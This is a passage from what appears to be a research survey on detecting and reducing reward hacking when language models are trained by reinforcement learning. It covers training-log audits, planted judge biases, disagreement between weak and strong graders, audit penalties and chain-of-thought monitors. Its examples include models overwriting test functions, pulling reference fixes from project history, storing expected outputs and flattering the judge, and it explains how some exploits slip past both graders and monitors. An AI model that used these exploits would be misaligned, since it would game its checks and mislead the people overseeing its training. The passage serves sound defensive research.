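The trend of the estimates was more informative than their level. With the first three checkpoints, it perfectly separated the types of exploit that later exceeded a rate of 10% from those that did not. With only the first two, a type that later exceeded 10% had the steeper trend in about 90% of comparisons with one that did not. But the test covered only 16 cases, and it was easy because eight of the ten that never exceeded 10% came from models trained on unrelated data. EleutherAI also used supervised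 fine-tuning on ready-made exploits instead of reinforcement learning, where a model has to discover them. The researchers think the trend is worth exploring as a warning signal, but conclude that the method can't be used to certify a training run as unlikely to produce reward hacking.

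## Anomalies in rewards and training logs

During the real training run, every episode leaves a record of the prompt, the output, the score and any commands the policy ran. Developers can search these records for signs of an exploit without judging what the model intended. Possible signs include sudden jumps in reward, many episodes with exactly the same score, reward that rises while the quality of the work stalls, and unusual access to files or websites, though all of these can also have innocent causes.

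### Jumps in reward

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes how a model learns a planted exploit. The company gave Llama 3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta, short writing tasks with explicit rules, and secretly added a reward for using one arbitrary word, such as "silver". In the runs where the model learned this exploit, the word went from appearing in almost no answers to about half of them in roughly 20 steps. The variance of the hidden reward within a group of answers peaked within two steps of that halfway point. This is expected because a reward that an answer earns with probability p has a variance proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at one half. The algorithm learns only from differences within a group, so it reinforces the exploit most strongly when about half of the answers use the word.

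Normal-looking logs early in a run are little reassurance, because training can make a rare behavior common if it is rewarded. Prime Intellect asked a model for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded the word "midnight". The share of stories containing the word rose from 1.56% before training to half by step 18. With "Tuesday", the share started at 0.16% and took much longer to rise, but it was at 47.7% and still climbing when the run ended at step 100.

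Genuine learning can also produce a sudden jump in reward. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on puzzles in an invented programming language. Before training, the model solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of the programs did so. The rate then jumped to nearly 100%, and the gain carried over to puzzles held out of training.

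*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) shows mathematically how reward can plateau and then jump when tasks require longer and longer chains of correct steps. At first, the few answers that earn reward on the longest tasks are mostly lucky guesses, which teach the policy nothing useful. Once the policy produces correct solutions often enough for training to reinforce them, reward rises quickly. GRPO gives a rare exploit the same large advantage as a rare correct solution, so developers can use a jump to decide when to read episodes, but they have to read them to learn whether the policy found a solution or an exploit.

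An exploit can also spread without a visible jump in any training metric. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a quirk that spread this way. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. It then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored outputs with the creature words higher. This comparison is simple, but someone has to suspect the right word first. OpenAI had first counted goblins because a safety researcher noticed a few and asked to include them in a check of verbal tics.

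### Repeated scores and unusual access

A large cluster of episodes at one exact score often means that the policy has found an output that earns the same partial credit every time. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, found such a cluster while training a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of up to nine agents. One task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in web browsers. Of 225 sessions, 53 scored exactly 28.74. A program that prints "error" for every input earns that score, which is 75% of the best honest result.

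Checking for clusters of identical scores is useful only when the grader can give many different scores. In the LeetCode environment, every full pass earns 3.5 whether it is honest or not, so a cluster at that score is not evidence of cheating. Even with a finer scale, honest attempts may share a score because they all lack the same feature, or because a server failure gave them all zero.

The commands a model runs and the files it opens can be more specific evidence. Some official SWE-bench images, the copies of the software that each task runs in, still contained later versions of the project, including the fix the model was supposed to write. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training Qwen3-32B in these images and searching the episodes for commands such as `git log --all`, which lists changes from every branch of a project, to count the model's attempts to find the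 fix.

Deleting the later versions doesn't stop an agent from getting them elsewhere. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that decided to download the newest version of the plotting library Matplotlib and read the relevant file there. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) argues that cleaning up the environment can't fully prevent such behavior, because it depends on how the policy gathers information. The paper's monitor therefore logs commands, network access, version-control operations, and the files the agent opens and edits.

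A suspicious command doesn't prove that the policy cheated. Programmers also read a project's history to find out when a bug appeared, and a keyword search can't distinguish that from looking for the fix. It helps to check whether sessions with the suspicious behavior get higher rewards. In one audit of OpenSWE, another set of code-repair tasks, Zarov and colleagues had already removed the later history, but 24 of 66 sessions fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Easier tasks could explain part of this more than tenfold difference, but probably not all of it.

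### Planted biases in a judging model

Reward that rises while quality stalls would be the most direct sign of reward hacking, but developers rarely have a separate measure of quality, because if they had one they would train on it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting flaws themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, covers tasks without a simple right answer, where a judging model scores each response against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria.

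CHERRL uses two judges, both based on Qwen3.5-27B. One scores the response against the rubric, which gives the clean reward $J_{\text{clean}}$. The other checks only for a planted bias and returns b = 1 if the response has the favored feature and b = 0 otherwise. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains with GRPO on the sum

$$J_{\text{train}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b$$

with α = 0.5 in the main experiments. The clean reward is itself a model's opinion, but it came close to human opinion in a small check. When two of the researchers scored responses from 24 training steps by the same rubrics, their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

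The researchers planted four biases, which reward particular words or phrases (lexical), polite or reassuring phrases (tone), responses that commend themselves (self-praise), and a fixed three-part structure (format). They tried each bias separately on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, a set of health questions, which gave eight settings with one run each.

The *reward gap* G(t) is the average difference between the training reward and the clean reward at step t. By the formula above, it equals α times the share of responses that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of responses earn it. A growing gap means that the bias is spreading. The gap can grow without quality falling, so detecting a drop in quality requires tracking the clean reward as well.

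To date the onset of hacking, the researchers combined the gap with a second measure, M(t). This is the share of responses with a training reward of at least 0.99 that match a text pattern for the shortcut. After averaging both measures over five steps, they defined the onset as the first step at which

$$G(t) \ge g \quad\text{and}\quad M(t) \ge m$$

They applied this rule with three values of g (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four of m (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They used the most common of the 12 results as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest as the ends of a range.

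| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | Not exploited | – | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
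| HealthBench | Format | Not exploited | – | – |

In the six exploited settings, the training reward kept rising after exploitation began, while the clean reward leveled off or fell. Exploiting a bias also lowered scores on outside tests. On IFBench, a benchmark for instruction following, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training on VerInstruct without a planted bias, while the three models that had exploited a bias scored between 23.7 and 27.3.

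A general benchmark could have missed this. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model from VerInstruct scored 10.5 and the model trained without a bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the benchmark's judge gives higher scores to some of the same habits. Developers who check quality with a second judging model may therefore see higher scores that come from a shared bias rather than better answers.

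### Why some biases took longer to find

The policy needed 362 more steps to exploit self-praise than to exploit the lexical bias on the same dataset. The researchers' explanation is that some shortcuts tend to accompany good work from the beginning. They measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_{\text{good}}\,(1-p_{\text{bad}})}{p_{\text{bad}}\,(1-p_{\text{good}})}$$

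Here $p_{\text{good}}$ is the share of good responses that use the shortcut, and $p_{\text{bad}}$ is the same share among bad responses. A response counts as good if its clean reward is above 0.5. A ratio of 1 means that the shortcut is equally common in good and bad responses. The ratio for self-praise on VerInstruct is 0.53, so the odds of finding self-praise in a good response are about half the odds in a bad one. For example, if 2% of the bad responses contained self-praise, about 1.1% of the good ones would.

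The proposed mechanism fits GRPO, which gives credit to a response as a whole. A habit that accompanies good work therefore becomes more common even without a bonus. If a habit accompanies poor work, ordinary learning makes it less common, while the bonus has the opposite effect.

In both datasets, a lower odds ratio always went with a later onset, but each dataset had only three exploited biases. The researchers repeated two settings, the format bias on VerInstruct and the lexical bias on HealthBench, with α = 0.3 and α = 1.0. They concluded that the relationship held, but it reverses when the two settings are compared. With α = 0.3, the format bias had an odds ratio of 0.88 and an onset at step 316, while the lexical bias had a lower ratio of 0.79 and a much earlier onset at step 133. With α = 1.0, the ratios were 0.95 and 0.87, and the onsets were at steps 262 and 70. The ratio also depends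 on the period measured. For the format bias at α = 0.5, it was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60.

Each setting had only one run, so differences in onset may also be due to chance. Deng and colleagues estimated how much onsets vary in their LeetCode environments by dividing ten runs of the same recipe into two sets of five. The median onsets of the two sets differed by 23.5% on average, and single runs should differ more. The gap between steps 68 and 91 could easily be chance, but the gap between steps 116 and 478 probably isn't. The odds ratio may help predict which biases a policy will find early, but six runs are too few to justify relying on it.

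Raising α, which sets the size of the bonus, from 0.3 to 1.0 also moved the onset of the lexical bias on HealthBench from step 133 to step 70. Bonus size matters in CHERRL because a larger bonus outweighs more of the differences in the clean reward. In the LeetCode environment, by contrast, the size of the reward for a pass cancels out of the advantage whenever every answer in a group compiles, because only two reward levels then remain.

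How quickly a bias spread after its discovery seems to depend on how easily the model can produce the favored feature. When explicitly asked for each feature, Qwen3-4B succeeded in at least 95% of attempts for the lexical, tone and self-praise biases but in only 66% for the format bias. During training, the format shortcut took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whatever the bonus. The lexical shortcut on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps with α = 0.5, so a search for sudden changes would find it much more easily than the format shortcut.

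In the two settings without hacking, the training reward and the clean reward stayed close. The researchers think reassuring phrases are too rare in instruction-following responses, and the rigid format too rare in health answers, for the policy to have found the bonus in time. They expect it would find the bonus in a longer run but did not test this. The judges in these two settings were as biased as the other six, but the bias could not have been detected from the logs.

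### Locating the onset from the log

Wang, Hao and colleagues also used CHERRL's known onsets to test detectors. They gave each detector a copy of the log with the prompts, responses, rubrics and training rewards, but without the clean reward or any information about the planted bias.

The researchers built a detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA), which is a language model with tools for reading episodes and running statistics. It usually starts by comparing early and late training steps. If late responses share a feature that early ones lack, it measures how common the feature is at steps in between to narrow down when it started to become more common. The researchers compared RHDA with Claude Code, a general coding agent that received the same log, and with two fixed monitors. The fixed monitors read three episodes, including the reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps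 and judged each step separately. One of them was also given the rewards. (A later section explains how monitors that read a model's chain of thought work.)

| Detector | Runs detected, of 6 | Total error in steps | Error beyond the reference ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 | 120 | 11 |
| RHDA with Qwen3.5-397B | 6 | 167 | 20 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 6 | 198 | 80 |
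| Claude Code with Sonnet | 6 | 269 | 86 |
| Claude Code with Opus | 6 | 274 | 224 |
| Claude Code with Haiku | 6 | 420 | 329 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 | 217 | 172 |
| Fixed monitor with rewards | 3 | 300 | 255 |

The fixed monitors' errors cover only the three runs they detected. RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus placed four onsets inside the reference range and the other two within six steps of it.

Both fixed monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. In one, the policy had learned to end its answers by telling the user to "feel free" to ask more. The phrase stands out only when answers from across the run are compared, because early ones rarely contain it and late ones often do. Seeing the rewards didn't help, since the monitor that saw them missed the same runs and made larger errors on the others.

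The fixed monitors used the same model as the best version of RHDA, so a weaker model can't explain their misses. But they read only about 0.1 million tokens per run, compared with RHDA's 1.7 million, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reading more from that of comparing steps. An agent that reads widely can still get the onset wrong if it skips the middle of the run. An early version of RHDA with another model looked mainly at the first and last steps of the VerInstruct lexical run and reported an onset at step 631 instead of 116. Even with the extra reading, RHDA with Qwen3.5-plus cost only about five cents per run.

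The biggest gap in the comparison is that all six logs contained hacking. The researchers had two runs with unexploited biases and others with no planted bias, but did not report how often the detectors would have raised false alarms on them. The detectors also worked with complete logs, where the late responses make the shortcut obvious. In a live run, an agent at step 120 would have to recognize the lexical bias on VerInstruct when it had been growing for only a few steps.

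The planted biases are also simpler than many real flaws. Each run had only one, and all of them concern style, so the shortcut is visible in the wording or layout of the response. An exploit in code may look like ordinary code, and if several exploits spread at once, it could be harder to tell when each began. RHDA sometimes found when a bias began but misidentified it, for instance by describing self-praise on HealthBench as a format template. A developer would have to identify the bias correctly before repairing the judge.

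### Auditing the logs of a large run

Zarov and colleagues audited logs on a much larger scale while training Avalon-M1-Mini in 147 environments, which included software projects, scientific questions, financial trading and games. The team had audited the environments before training, but found many kinds of flaw only in the model's training episodes.

They ran an audit of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions every one to three days. A session is one attempt by a whole team of agents. A program condensed each session into a record of its tool results, rewards, errors and reason for ending. The auditors then ran four kinds of checks on these records.

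- Checks for impossible events looked for sessions with more than one final result, for results accepted after the session had ended, and for rewards that were not finite numbers.
- Health checks measured how many sessions crashed or failed for technical reasons.
- Signature checks searched commands and outputs for known warning signs, such as reading the grader's files, looking up later versions of a project, or downloading from code-hosting websites.
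- Score checks looked for clusters at one exact score. For the three best sessions in each environment, the team also reconstructed the submitted work and examined what it did.

Before acting on a finding, they confirmed it in the raw event logs. These logs were stored outside the *sandbox*, the isolated system where the agents worked. This mattered because the agents had administrator rights inside the sandbox and could change almost any file there.

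During the run, the team made 305 fixes in the code repositories of 114 environments. For each kind of fix, the table gives the number of environments that needed at least one, so an environment can appear in several rows.

| Problem | Example | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference answers | Feedback lists the names of hidden tests | 60 |
| Recoverable solutions | The fix is in the project's history or online | 14 |
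| Delegation | A program "written from scratch" calls an existing one | 15 |
| Lookup tables | A program stores the expected outputs | 2 |
| Credit for constant answers | Reporting failure every time earns much of the score | 16 |
| Poor reward design | The reward grows with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| Technical failures that end sessions | The sandbox runs out of memory | 49 |
| Wrong grading or broken tasks | The grader uses a wrong reference answer | 34 |

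These figures count repairs rather than exploits, since an environment that leaked reference answers needed a fix whether or not the policy had learned to use them.

Reconstructing the best sessions was useful because some exploits were elaborate. One task was to write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into something a computer can run. The agents had access to the test programs and to the standard compiler GCC. To catch stored answers, the grader also used copies of the test programs with different variable names and spacing. One agent ran GCC on the originals and stored the outputs in a table that ignored names and spacing when matching programs. The table matched all 518 altered programs and earned a score of 1,247, compared with 289 for the best honest attempt. After the team started altering the structure of the code, the table failed on 98.6% of the altered programs.

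A model can also score high by remembering answers, which its commands would not reveal. In an environment for betting on cricket matches, the model won 61.8% of its bets, although the market odds implied it would win 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues suspect that it remembered results from its original training data. A signature check would not detect this, and a model that was better at forecasting could achieve the same win rate.

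A cryptography task required a program that accepts valid test cases and rejects invalid ones. The grader multiplied the success rates on the two kinds, so a program that always accepts scores 1 × 0 = 0, but one that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a quarter of the available credit. In a simulation, random guessing scored about 12,200 points, eight times as many as a partial but genuine implementation. The repaired grader uses Youden's J, which adds the two success rates and subtracts 1. Always accepting then scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and guessing scores 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Developers can test for such flaws before training by submitting empty, constant and random answers to every grader.

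Technical failures can also distort the reward. If an environment crashes and returns a score of zero, GRPO treats the attempt as bad. Some kinds of work cause more crashes, so the policy may learn to avoid that work even when it is the right approach. Some of the repairs blocked legitimate programs, so the team measured the effect of new restrictions on real sessions and made blocks easy to reverse.

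The audits provide no estimate of recall, because nobody knows how many exploits the checks missed. Signature checks depend on knowing what to search for. The score checks could miss an exploit whose scores are widely spread and that doesn't appear in the top three sessions.

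## Disagreement between graders

Searching logs works best when developers already know what an exploit looks like. A more general method is to grade the same episode twice. The *weak grader* is a quick check that sets the reward during training, such as a short list of tests. The *strong grader* is a slower or more careful check, such as a full test suite or a second judging model. An episode that passes the weak grader but fails the strong one may contain an exploit, whatever form it takes.

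### What each pair of verdicts can mean

| | Strong grader accepts | Strong grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak grader accepts** | Correct work, or an exploit that both graders miss | Exploit, or a strong grader that is too strict |
| **Weak grader rejects** | Weak grader too strict, or strong grader too lenient | Honest error, or a failed exploit |

In the LeetCode environment, the weak grader is `run_tests`, which the model can replace, and the strong grader runs the puzzle's real tests. In Countdown-Code, the strong grader checks the answer against the original numbers and target, so altering the target no longer makes a wrong answer pass.

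The upper right cell also includes accidental passes, so a single disagreement doesn't show that the policy has learned to cheat. Running the strong grader only on passing episodes saves money, but it leaves the lower left cell empty, so developers can't find weak graders that reject correct work.

The upper left cell can also hide hacking habits. By the end of the LeetCode run that Li and colleagues continued without audits, 37% of the answers were correct. All of those correct answers also replaced `run_tests`, but the two graders agreed on them, so disagreement was most common on puzzles the policy couldn't solve. Policies trained with one of the less successful audit methods described below replaced the test function on 99% of attempts at the easiest third of held-out puzzles and 94% at the hardest third. Only 2% of attempts at the easiest third were hacks in the strict sense, compared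 with 32% at the hardest third, so a developer who compared graders only on easy puzzles would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

### Estimating the exploit rate from a sample

Strong graders are often too expensive to run on every episode. For software tasks, *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (2025) notes that the sandboxes for running tests are heavy and fragile and that thorough tests are rare. The paper proposes a model that judges patches by reading them, with an accuracy of 72.2%. At that accuracy, disagreements would be hard to interpret. If 5% of passing patches were exploits and the model were equally accurate on good and bad patches, it would reject about 30% of passing patches, and only 12% of those would be exploits.

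Developers can instead run a more reliable grader on a random sample. Suppose they check passing episode i with a known probability $\pi_i$. The estimated exploit rate is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S}\frac{h_i}{\pi_i}$$

where N is the number of episodes, S is the set of passes they checked, and $h_i$ is 1 if the strong grader rejects the episode and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the probability lets each exploit in the sample stand for the similar ones outside it.

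For example, if a training step has 256 episodes and the developers check each passing episode with a probability of one quarter, finding 8 exploits gives an estimate of 32, or 12.5% of all episodes. The probability can also vary between episodes. If they check every passing episode that has suspicious commands and a tenth of the others, and find 5 exploits in the first group and 2 in the second, they estimate 5 + 2 × 10 = 25 exploits.

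These estimates equal the true rate on average if the strong grader is right and every passing episode has some chance of selection, but any one estimate can be far off. With 32 real exploits and a selection probability of one quarter, the standard deviation is about 10 exploits. At one in twenty, it is about 25, so developers would have to pool many steps to get a useful figure.

### Choosing a reward for a caught hack

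An audit can also change what the policy learns if developers lower the reward for each hack they catch. Li and colleagues studied how to reduce hacking this way with a limited number of strong checks. They started from policies that were already hacking and trained them for 40 more steps.

| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Answers per step | 16 each to 16 puzzles | 8 each to 32 puzzles |
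| Hacks at the start | 24.2% | 25.4% |
| Audit budget, as a share of passes | 33% | 28% |
| Reward for a pass | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Reward for a well-formed failure | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reward for a caught hack | −2.5 | −0.8 |

Li and colleagues used a *reflected penalty*, which gives a caught hack a lower reward than other failures. If a pass earns a and a failure earns b, a caught hack earns 2b − a, which is as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it. A more obvious choice is to give a caught hack the same reward as any other failure.

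For example, if a LeetCode group of sixteen answers has four hacks and twelve honest failures, the mean reward without an audit is (4 × 3.5 + 12 × 0.5)/16 = 1.25, and the standard deviation is 1.34. Each hack has an advantage of (3.5 − 1.25)/1.34 = 1.68, and each failure has −0.56. With the reflected penalty, each hack gets a reward of −2.5 instead. The mean drops to −0.25 and the standard deviation stays the same, so both advantages change sign.

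| Reward for the four hacks | Advantage of each hack | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (not caught) | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| 0.5 (same as a failure) | 0 | 0 |
| −2.5 (reflected penalty) | −1.68 | +0.56 |

If the hacks earn 0.5, all sixteen rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. The reflected penalty makes the hacks less likely, but it also makes the twelve wrong answers slightly more likely, since they now have the highest rewards in the group.

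### Choosing which passes to audit

A hack gets its largest advantage when few other answers in its group pass. In a group with a single pass, one strong check can reverse an advantage of 3.75. A group with twelve passes takes twelve checks to audit, and each pass has an advantage of only 0.56. Li and colleagues therefore audited whole groups, starting with those that had the fewest passes, until they had used the budget. They compared this with auditing groups in random order and auditing single answers at random, using the same penalty and the same share of passes.

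The table covers the last ten steps in LeetCode, except for the final column, which counts checks over all 40 steps. Each audit method had three runs, and there was one run without audits.

| Order of audits | Hacks | Answers that replace `run_tests` | Strong checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 0.1–0.4% | 1,314–1,385 |
| Groups in random order | 36–52% | 84–95% | 2,451–2,714 |
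| Single answers at random | 46–56% | 91–93% | About 2,650 |
| No audits | 53% | 98% | 0 |

Starting with the fewest passes nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps. It also needed only half as many checks (about 13% of all answers in the run), because the budget was a share of the passes and there were fewer passes once the hacks disappeared.

A simplified calculation helps explain why random audits failed. If a group's passes are all hacks with advantage A, and developers audit such groups with probability p and apply the reflected penalty, the average advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. This is positive unless they audit at least half of such groups. With p = 0.33, training still reinforces the hacks at about a third of the original strength. If developers instead start with the groups that have the fewest passes, they reverse the largest advantages almost every time and leave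 the smaller ones alone. These groups also contained a higher share of hacks. In the first five steps, 55% to 63% of checks in this order found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% in random order.

In Countdown-Code, one run that audited groups in random order ended at 50% hacks, compared with 0.1% when audits started with the groups that had the fewest passes. The model trained with the second order also solved 5.3 percentage points more of the held-out problems. In LeetCode, eliminating the hacks made no detectable difference to held-out accuracy within 40 steps.

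The penalty for caught hacks mattered as much as the order in which groups were audited. When caught hacks received a reward of 0.5, auditing the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step left 46% hacks, no better than auditing eight random groups. With the reflected penalty of −2.5, the same rule left 0.04%. Even auditing every pass left between 1% and 21% hacks in three runs when caught hacks received 0.5, but none when they received −2.5. This is probably because correct answers that also replace `run_tests` still receive full reward, and removing the hacks' advantage isn't enough to offset that.

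Auditing also needed a minimum budget to work. Auditing 20% of passes stopped the hacking in LeetCode, but auditing 10% left it above 40%. At the lower budget, a penalty of −11.5 worked only temporarily. The hacking rate was back up to 10% by the end of the run and reached 45% within ten steps when training continued. Larger penalties have a limited effect because dividing by the standard deviation keeps every advantage in a group of sixteen above −3.75. Multiplying the change in the advantages after that division did work at the 10% budget, though only one run tested it.

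Inverse-probability weights can correct rewards as well as estimates, but this adds sampling noise to training. In Countdown-Code, the weighted penalty for an answer audited with probability 0.28 is −5.94. Li and colleagues found that these weighted penalties, without the division by the standard deviation, also cut hacking to below 1%. However, the resulting policies' accuracy on held-out problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with the method that starts with the fewest passes. Auditing every pass gave nearly the same accuracy as that method, so the drop in accuracy came from the randomness of the sampling rather than the correction that the weights approximate.

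All of these runs used small models, lasted 40 steps and started after hacking had emerged. Nobody has tested whether the hacking returns in a longer run. In both environments, it was also practical to run the strong grader on every answer, as the researchers did for their measurements.

### Projected audit correction

Audits can also change the training update without changing any rewards. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proposes a method called projected audit correction, which works in three steps.

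1. Estimate g, the direction in which to move the model's parameters so that the weak grader accepts more answers.
2. Use the audited hacks to estimate h, the direction that would make hacks more common. Each audited hack gets an inverse-probability weight.
3. Remove the part of h that points along g, and move the parameters against what remains.

The correction added to the normal update is

$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

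where λ sets its strength. Simply moving against h could also make correct answers less common, because hacks and correct answers depend on the same parameters. Since u is at right angles to g, a very small step along u leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. If the weak grader accepts every correct answer, the accepted answers consist only of correct ones and hacks, so any drop in hacks means an equal rise in correct answers. Hacks become less common only if the correction is stronger than the push toward them from the reward.

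Moya and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2-0.5B to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The weak grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had the right last two digits but was otherwise wrong, so copying it was a hack. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. Without the correction, the grader accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

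Auditing a random quarter was enough here, although auditing a random third had failed in LeetCode. The weights make up for the hacks that the audit misses, and the correction doesn't go through GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The task was also much easier, because there was only one known hack and the model had already seen many correct answers.

The method did badly in its one test in Countdown-Code. Li and colleagues found that the original version made the policy collapse within one step, so they adapted the projection to their optimizer. With the adapted version, hacking rose to 65%, compared with 15% without the projection, and only 18% of answers were correct. This was a single run of a modified method, but it means the success with digit replacement may not carry over to other tasks.

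### Evaluator stress tests

When no strong grader is available, developers can alter an answer and run the weak grader again. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, call this an *evaluator stress test*. They create five versions of an answer with a different form, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. They create another five that keep the form but paraphrase the content or extract its main points. If $\Delta_{\text{form}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ are the average drops in score, the test statistic is

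$$G = \frac{\Delta_{\text{form}}}{\Delta_{\text{form}}+\Delta_{\text{content}}+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high G means that the score depends mostly on form, and the test flags values above 0.6.

In one example, changing the form of a good summary lowered its score by 0.08 and changing the content lowered it by 0.15, so G is about 0.35. For a repetitive summary full of bullet points, changing the form lowered the score by 0.31 but changing the content raised it by 0.12, so G is about 1.6, although the paper describes it as always between 0 and 1. If the content changes had raised the score by more than 0.31, G would have been negative and the test would not have flagged the summary. Paraphrasing is also a doubtful way to test content, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, so a fair judge's score should hardly change.

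Akter and colleagues combined the stress test with two other detectors, one that tracks whether the judge's scores still agree with human scores and one that looks for correct answers reached by invalid reasoning. On 1,200 human-labeled examples, they report an overall precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged answers that really exploited the judge) and an overall recall of 78.6% (the share of such answers that the detectors flagged). These figures are identical to those for the best of eight combinations of task and judge. The average over all eight is about 72% precision and 76% recall.

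The stress test seems to add a modest amount. Removing it lowered the combined F1 score, which balances precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694. Using only the disagreement among several reward models gave an F1 score of 0.687.

The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall for stress tests on 2,156 episodes from games, simulated robots and similar environments. However, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures, on the same number of episodes, for six detectors. Stress tests alter an episode and grade it again, which none of those detectors does, so the figures are not evidence that stress tests work.

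A stress test can detect only exploits that depend on what it alters. Used alone, the stress test caught 76% of the answers that exploited the judge through their form, but only 12% to 18% of those that used confident false statements, flattering agreement or invented citations. The detector that compared the judge's scores with human scores caught 67% to 71% of these three kinds, but it required collecting human scores during training.

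### When the strong grader is wrong

The audit methods of Li and colleagues and of Moya and colleagues assume that the strong grader is reliable and that its errors don't depend on the policy. Neither paper tests these assumptions during training. The strong graders in Countdown-Code and the digit task only have to check exact rules, but developers of most other environments have no such check.

The reflected penalty can do a lot of damage when a strong grader rejects correct work. If only one of sixteen answers solves a hard puzzle and the strong grader wrongly rejects it, that answer's reward becomes −2.5 and its advantage changes from +3.75 to −3.75. Auditing the groups with the fewest passes first makes this more likely, because those groups include the hard puzzles where correct answers are rare. The risk is realistic, since most of the tests Rajan's model wrote to block exploits also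 rejected the reference fix.

Even a constant error rate matters more as training makes hacks rarer. Suppose 40% of answers are correct and the strong grader wrongly rejects 2% of those, or 0.8% of all answers. When 24% of all answers are hacks, almost every disagreement is a real exploit. Once hacks drop to 0.1%, about eight in nine disagreements are the strong grader's errors, and penalizing them pushes the policy away from correct work.

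An exploit that both graders accept gets no penalty, and penalizing other exploits in its group can increase its advantage. For example, a LeetCode group might contain two exploits that the strong grader detects, one that it misses, and thirteen failures. Without an audit, all three exploits pass and each has an advantage of 2.02. After the audit, the two detected exploits each have an advantage of −2.12 and the undetected one has 2.40. Because the strong grader's verdicts now affect the reward, the policy can learn exploits that the strong grader misses, just as it learned ones that the weak grader misses.

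Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone can't reveal the weak grader's errors. Their proof compares two runs with the same prompts, the same grader and the same random choices. Every accepted answer is correct in one run, but some are wrong in the other. The grader gives the same rewards in both, so the policies receive the same updates and the records are identical. A monitor that relies only on those records must give both runs the same verdict, which is wrong for one of them. The same reasoning applies after adding a strong grader, if both graders accept the wrong answers. The proof doesn't cover a monitor with other knowledge of the task, such as a person who can tell that a program doesn't do what the puzzle requires.

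Two graders are more likely to share a blind spot if they work in similar ways. Two test suites by the same programmer may omit the same case, and two judging models may both give higher scores to the same style, as the Arena-Hard score of CHERRL's self-praising model suggested. Combining different kinds of checks, such as running code and having a person read it, reduces this risk. To look for errors that the graders still share, developers need people to review a sample that includes answers both graders passed.

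## Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Two graders can accept the same bad answer because both judge only the policy's output. Reasoning models also write a *chain of thought*, the text in which they work through a task before acting or answering. If a policy plans to exploit a flaw, the plan may appear in that text, and a monitor that reads it can flag the episode even when every grader accepts the result.

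### What the monitor reads

The monitor is usually a second language model with a fixed prompt that describes what counts as an exploit. For each episode, it receives the task, the policy's reasoning, the commands with their results, and the final answer. It then returns either a verdict on whether the episode contains an exploit or a score. If it returns a score, developers have to choose a threshold for flagging episodes. A lower threshold raises recall but also the false-positive rate (the share of legitimate episodes that the monitor flags). Developers then read the flagged episodes and repair the environment.

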